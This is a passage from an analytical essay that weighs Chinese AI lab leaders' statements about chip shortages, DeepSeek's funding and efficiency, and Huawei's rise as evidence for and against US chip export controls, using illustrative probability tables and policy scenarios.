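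DeepSeek was then about to sign agreements with investors for a second funding round. On 24 July Bloomberg reported that the company had told some of them it was pausing the signing. Fan and Li's sources said this was partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports.

On 4 August the Chinese magazine Caijing reported that DeepSeek had resumed the paused round (Zhang, 2026, *China's DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion*). DeepSeek now wanted to raise 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion, slightly above the minimum of 480 billion it had sought in July. The company and its investors hoped to keep the deal low-key this time (The Standard, *DeepSeek resumes second funding round at pre money valuation of 500b yuan*). The round closed in October at 105.5 billion yuan, more than twice the August target.

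So the leak did Liang little lasting financial harm. The large share of state capital in the round suggests it didn't do him much political harm either. But to judge whether he was being honest in May, we need to know what he stood to lose when he spoke.

He was telling investors who had not yet signed that DeepSeek was behind and could not buy enough chips or afford to train the largest models. Any of this could have made them offer less or decide not to invest. His reported anger suggests that he expected the meeting to stay private, so he probably wasn't trying to influence Washington or the Chinese public. His remarks were therefore partly against his own interest, which makes it less likely that he made them for gain.

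Admitting a compute shortage is only partly against a founder's interest, because it is also the most comfortable explanation for a lag that he can give investors. Their money may help him get more chips, whereas they may doubt the whole company if he says his researchers lack ideas. Liang also softened the bad news by telling investors that DeepSeek was not short of money or resources in the long run, and that China had done the job with a twentieth of the American compute. With so many investors eager to get in, he risked little by being frank.

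His anger doesn't confirm what he said about compute. He may have been just as upset about the publication of his chip count, his remarks about a competitor's motives for open source, or the line about "noncompliant" cards.

### How much should a claim change our minds?

A rough calculation shows how much motives can weaken a claim as evidence. Imagine 200 labs, half of them with a serious chip shortage. Leaders with plenty to gain from complaining might publicly claim a shortage 80 per cent of the time when it is real and 60 per cent when it isn't. We would then hear 140 claims, 80 of them true, so a single claim would raise the probability of a shortage from 50 to only 57 per cent.

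A private remark that could hurt the speaker is better evidence than a public one because leaders seldom make it falsely. If they would make it 70 per cent of the time when the shortage is real and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't, then in 100 cases of each we would hear it 90 times, and it would be true 70 of those times, or 78 per cent. This holds even though leaders make the private remark less often than the public one when the shortage is real.

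The table adds two more cases. All the percentages in the first two columns of figures are invented.

| Kind of remark | Chance of hearing it if the shortage is real | Chance if it isn't | Probability of a shortage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public complaint | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Costly private complaint | 70% | 20% | 78% |
| Private complaint while raising money | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| Public assurance that all is well | 90% | 95% | 49% |

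Liang's remarks in May probably fall between the two kinds of private complaint. Ren's interview is like the case in the last row. He would almost certainly have sounded confident on the front page of People's Daily whatever the state of China's chip supply, so his confidence is very weak evidence either way.

### When several speakers agree

Several weak claims can add up to strong evidence only if the speakers are independent. If three leaders each make a public complaint of the kind in the first row, and would have done so regardless of the others, the probability rises to 70 per cent. It stays at 57 per cent if two of them are only repeating the third.

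The speakers are far from independent of one another. Tencent put 10 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's two funding rounds, according to JRJ, so by the time Lau complained about the US rule in November 2026, his company owned part of Liang's. Tencent has also invested in Lin's new company, and both Tencent and Alibaba have invested in Zhipu. When one of these companies gets more chips or looser rules, the others may well benefit.

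The speakers also get their information from each other. At AGI-Next, Tang mentioned delivery work at Lin's lab just after hearing Lin describe it, so his remark doesn't independently confirm Lin's account.

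## Do the statements show that export controls work?

Supporters and critics of the US chip controls quote the same few Chinese lab leaders. Supporters say the leaders' complaints about chips show that the controls are constraining Chinese labs. Critics reply that the same leaders also describe increasingly efficient models and a growing Chinese chip industry, and that the controls encouraged both.

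### What supporters make of the remarks

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, and many commentators took its low cost as a sign that export controls had failed. Supporters of the controls replied by citing Liang's July 2024 remark about bans on chip shipments. *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, quotes the remark as clear proof that the lack of advanced chips is DeepSeek's "primary bottleneck". RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, calls the embargo the company's "primary constraint".

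The word "primary" comes from the two texts, not from Liang. He ranked chips above money but not above anything else, and in the same interview he blamed much of China's lag on a lack of originality. Both texts overstate what his remark shows, which is that he wanted chips he couldn't buy.

Supporters of export controls have a better argument that doesn't depend on Liang's statements. FAI pointed out that the controls had only covered chips like the H800 since October 2023, and that Chinese labs were still using older stock. If the limit on chip performance stays fixed while Nvidia's chips improve, the legal chips fall further behind with each generation. Washington has since raised the limit, but the H200 it now allows is a generation older than Blackwell.

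The same month, Amodei defended the controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He didn't cite Liang, but partly contradicted him by writing that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than US companies. He relied on the report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major US labs had. But that total included the much weaker H20s, so he probably overstated DeepSeek's computing power.

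Amodei argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade in chips, but hardly $100 billion. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and he wanted the controls to keep China from getting that many. By this standard they have only partly succeeded. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s in early 2026, although many companies share them and DeepSeek had only about 20,000. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the controls, because he runs a company that competes with DeepSeek.

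By 2026, supporters of export controls had more leaders to cite. David Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that compute was likely to decide the race between the US and China. Feith also said that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other companies had publicly called limited access to advanced chips "the major constraint on their ambitions to dominate AI". This overstates what they had said in public by then. Lin had blamed customer deliveries, Yao had ranked culture above hardware, and Lau had told investors that Tencent had enough chips for itself. Tencent's management did blame "policy limits" for a GPU shortage in May, but it also blamed low domestic capacity.

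The transcript that leaked six weeks later would have supported Feith's argument better. In the version Li and Wen published, Liang said that DeepSeek was willing to scale up but didn't have enough computing power. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) is typical of how supporters of export controls could read it.

### What critics find in the same record

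Nine days after R1 came out, Brookings published an early version of the critics' case that export controls may be speeding up Chinese AI. It argued that engineers who can't add chips have to find ways to use fewer, while American labs with plenty of compute are under less pressure to do so. It also predicted that China will eventually make leading chips of its own and will then have both the chips and the efficient methods.

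Jensen Huang is more concerned with who sells the chips. "There's no question we need to have American tech stack in China," he said in March 2026, according to Analytics Drift, a technology site. He argues that if Chinese labs can't buy American hardware, they will build up a rival to it. Huang wants to sell chips in China, so his motive is at least as obvious as Amodei's, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

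Critics of export controls can cite Liang's remarks on domestic chips. He told his investors that Chinese chips had a "historic" opportunity and that the protection CUDA gives Nvidia was quickly crumbling, partly because AI can now write the code that once tied customers to it. Phoenix Tech also quotes his commercial argument that developing computing and gaming chips together made sense when the market for computing chips was smaller, but that this market is now the larger of the two and can support its own designs.

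Liang also said that Huawei's Ascend 950 systems could fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 at limited extra cost, apart from the four-to-one chip ratio and the two-year delay. He expected China to produce the most AI in the long run, and possibly the most chips, because it has the most electricity and manufacturing capacity. According to ChinaTalk, he spoke of a "historic mission" when he described how China would escape its dependence on foreign hardware.

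Liang described a shortage that hurts now but that he expected China to overcome in a few years. Each side has quoted only the half that suits it, which is misleading either way. The headline in TechNews, for example, gave his forecast that the shortage will end but not that he expected production to hold Huawei back through 2028.

### Four claims

The argument that the controls work has four parts, and each depends on the one above it.

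| Claim | What the statements add | What else would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs are short of chips | Good evidence, above all Liang's private remarks | Prices, rationing, counts of chips |
| US controls cause much of the shortage | Some evidence, but several speakers name other causes | Changes in smuggling and prices when the rules change |
| The shortage slows the labs' models | A little evidence, mostly from DeepSeek | How far Chinese models lag as the rules tighten or loosen |
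| The delay is worth its costs | Nothing | Forecasts of AI progress and of China's chip industry |

Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of the first three claims, given that the earlier ones are true, should be only about 73 per cent sure that all three are true (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That figure leaves out the question of costs.

Few people dispute the shortage itself. The labs' conduct and the high price of smuggled chips are consistent with the statements. In December 2026 Jing Yang, who heads The Information's Asia bureau, discussed in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026) why DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than compute.

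A lab leader knows which orders a supplier turned down, but not always which government was responsible. Liang told investors in May 2026 that China faced restrictions on buying advanced chips. Zhang, not Liang, explained to Yicai's readers that this meant US export controls, and Beijing was also discouraging purchases at the time. Changes in the US rules give better evidence of the cause. CSIS, citing The Information, says there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800 in China. Smuggling grew after Washington banned those chips, and it was also brisk in the months when the H20 was blocked. A worldwide chip shortage can't explain why smuggling into China followed the US rules so closely.

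It is harder to show that the shortage slows the models, because no one can observe what DeepSeek would have built with ten times the chips. Its researchers blamed limited training compute for one weakness of V3.2, and Lau predicted a delay to Tencent's next model. But Liang said China would need about a year to catch up on high-quality data, however much it spent on chips, so part of the lag would remain even without export controls.

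One rough comparison suggests the lag has grown. In January 2025 Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 to be close to US models that were 7 to 10 months older. In May 2026 Liang gave figures for China's lag from 6 months to two years, most of them a year or more. But the two men may have measured different things, and the lag could also have grown because the US labs have more money.

### Is the delay worth its costs?

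Chinese lab leaders have no special knowledge of how much a delay benefits the United States. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, argues that this depends on how AI develops. If AI systems soon learn to build their own successors without human help, whoever has such systems first might gain a lead that no one can overtake. A delay of even a few months could then matter a great deal, but it would matter much less if the effects build up slowly. Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls add that the United States can slow its own AI development for safety only if China slows down too. Huang and his allies regard self-improving AI as one more step in normal progress.

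The drawbacks of export controls include Nvidia's lost sales and the growth of Chinese competitors. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who supports the controls, named another in Fortune (2025). She said they had put China "on high alert that chips are a strategic technology" and had given companies around the world a reason to avoid American components. She thought this harm was already done and wanted Washington to concentrate on making the controls work.

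Each year that Chinese labs can't buy from Nvidia, some of their money goes to Huawei and other Chinese chip designers, so the controls are still doing some harm to the United States. If all the harm were already done, lifting the controls wouldn't reverse it, which would be a reason to keep them even if imposing them was a mistake.

### Does scarcity make Chinese labs more efficient?

The best evidence that export controls work comes from the design of DeepSeek's models. According to CSIS, the analyst Ben Thompson noticed that many of DeepSeek's methods are ideal for chips with slow connections between them, the weakness Nvidia had built into the H800. A lab with unrestricted H100s would have had less reason to develop them.

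Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies had turned to algorithms and engineering to make up for having less compute. One example is DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which Zhipu has also adopted. It cuts the computation and memory a model needs to relate the parts of a text to each other. Liang and Lin both argued that rich labs have little reason to economise.

But DeepSeek had reasons to use computing power efficiently before it ran short of chips. It grew out of a hedge fund, and high-speed trading firms spend heavily on getting the most out of their computers because a few billionths of a second can decide a trade. Liang also told the investors that his researchers want the models to be cheap because they are ordinary people who know what it means to pay for a service, while a purely commercial company has little incentive to make its models so efficient.

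Amodei argued that DeepSeek's efficiency was in line with the usual trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. V3 was about a year newer than the US models he compared it with, and he judged it only as good as they would have been with half the compute. Training it for an eighth of their cost would therefore have been normal.

That calculation can be checked against a slower trend. RAND's researchers write that better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. With the same allowance for quality, the expected saving would be a factor of 5.7. Amodei put the cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million, that was 5.4 times the $5.6 million for V3. This saving is close to what the slower trend predicts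 and smaller than what Amodei's predicts. On these figures, DeepSeek was about as efficient as a good lab should have been at the time. But the figures are rough and describe one model from 2024, which DeepSeek trained on chips bought before the tighter rules.

### Who gains from a more efficient method?

Even if scarcity produces better methods, labs with more chips can use those methods too. In Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40 per cent of a set of coding tasks and one that costs $100 million solves 60 per cent, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points. If a poor lab spends $10 million and a rich one $100 million, and the poor lab finds a method that doubles what each dollar achieves, that doubling is worth about 6 points on the same scale.

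| | Poor lab | Rich lab | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Only the poor lab has the method | 46% | 60% | 14 points |
| Both labs have it | 46% | 66% | 20 points |

DeepSeek publishes its methods, so the last row is closer to reality. CSIS reports that US companies soon began adapting these methods, some of which they had already discovered independently and kept secret. Publishing the ones they already had didn't help the US companies, but it still helped other Chinese labs.

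The reply is sound about the lead, but it is less reassuring to someone who worries about what Chinese models can do in absolute terms, because the poor lab has still improved from 40 to 46 per cent. If a dangerous task needs a score of 45, the poor lab can now do it, however far ahead the rich lab is. Supporters of the controls can therefore welcome DeepSeek's discoveries if they want the United States to stay ahead, but not if they want to keep a particular ability out of China's hands.

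RAND's researchers also argue that if less compute led to better innovation, start-ups with few chips would be leading the field. But few critics claim that less compute leads to better innovation overall. A shortage could speed up a lab's search for efficient methods and still leave it behind overall.

To settle this, researchers would have to compare how quickly Chinese and American labs get more out of the same amount of compute, before and after each tightening of the rules. They can't, because the leading US labs don't publish the size of their models or training runs. The closest thing to such a measurement is Liang's 2024 estimate of a fourfold gap, which is out of date. If the gap has narrowed to twofold as chips became scarcer, that would support the critics, but if it is still fourfold, Chinese labs' efficiency has only kept pace with other labs'.

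### Have the controls given Huawei its customers?

Here the statements support the critics more. In 2024 Liang complained that many Chinese chip projects couldn't get started because they had no technical community to support them, "only second-hand information", in the translation CyberScoop quotes. Two years later DeepSeek was buying Huawei's chips to help build that community, and Liang said Chinese chips would struggle to replace Nvidia's if he could buy Nvidia's freely. If he had been able to, he would hardly have put as much work into Huawei's software.

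By 2025 China was 41 per cent self-sufficient in AI chips, up from less than a tenth in 2020, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. Nvidia, which once had more than 95 per cent of the Chinese market, now has less than 60. These figures exaggerate the growth of Chinese chipmaking, because the domestic share also rises when imports fall. If Chinese factories make 40 chips and the country imports 360, its self-sufficiency is 10 per cent. If imports then fall to 60, it rises to 40 per cent without any increase in production.

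The controls on chips and the controls on chipmaking also have opposite effects on Huawei. A ban on Nvidia's best chips sends customers to Huawei, while the restrictions on machines and memory limit how many chips it can make for them. Huang's argument counts against the chip controls but has little bearing on the chipmaking controls.

Looser rules might not bring the customers back either. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in April 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China because the Chinese government had not let companies buy them. Beijing seems determined to rely less on American chips whatever Washington allows, and American policy probably made it more determined.

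Rhodium Group estimated how the two approaches would change the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies.

| US policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: Chinese companies rent compute from the big US cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Tighter: strict enforcement on rental and smuggling, and no more H200 licences | 12 | 17 | 5 |

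Suppose Huang is entirely right that looser rules keep Chinese chipmaking weak and tighter rules make it grow fast. In these scenarios, the United States would have five times China's compute in 2030 under either policy, and a larger lead in 2027 under the tighter one. Strict controls therefore wouldn't backfire before 2030. They might afterward, because China would have a strong chip industry of its own, whereas under the looser policy it would still be renting compute that the United States could cut off.

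The most direct test would be to let Chinese labs buy H200s for a year without US or Chinese limits, and count how many still ordered from Huawei. Beijing has shown no sign of allowing that. For now, the best thing to watch is the output of Chinese memory factories, because Huawei needs it to supply its new customers and become a serious rival to Nvidia.
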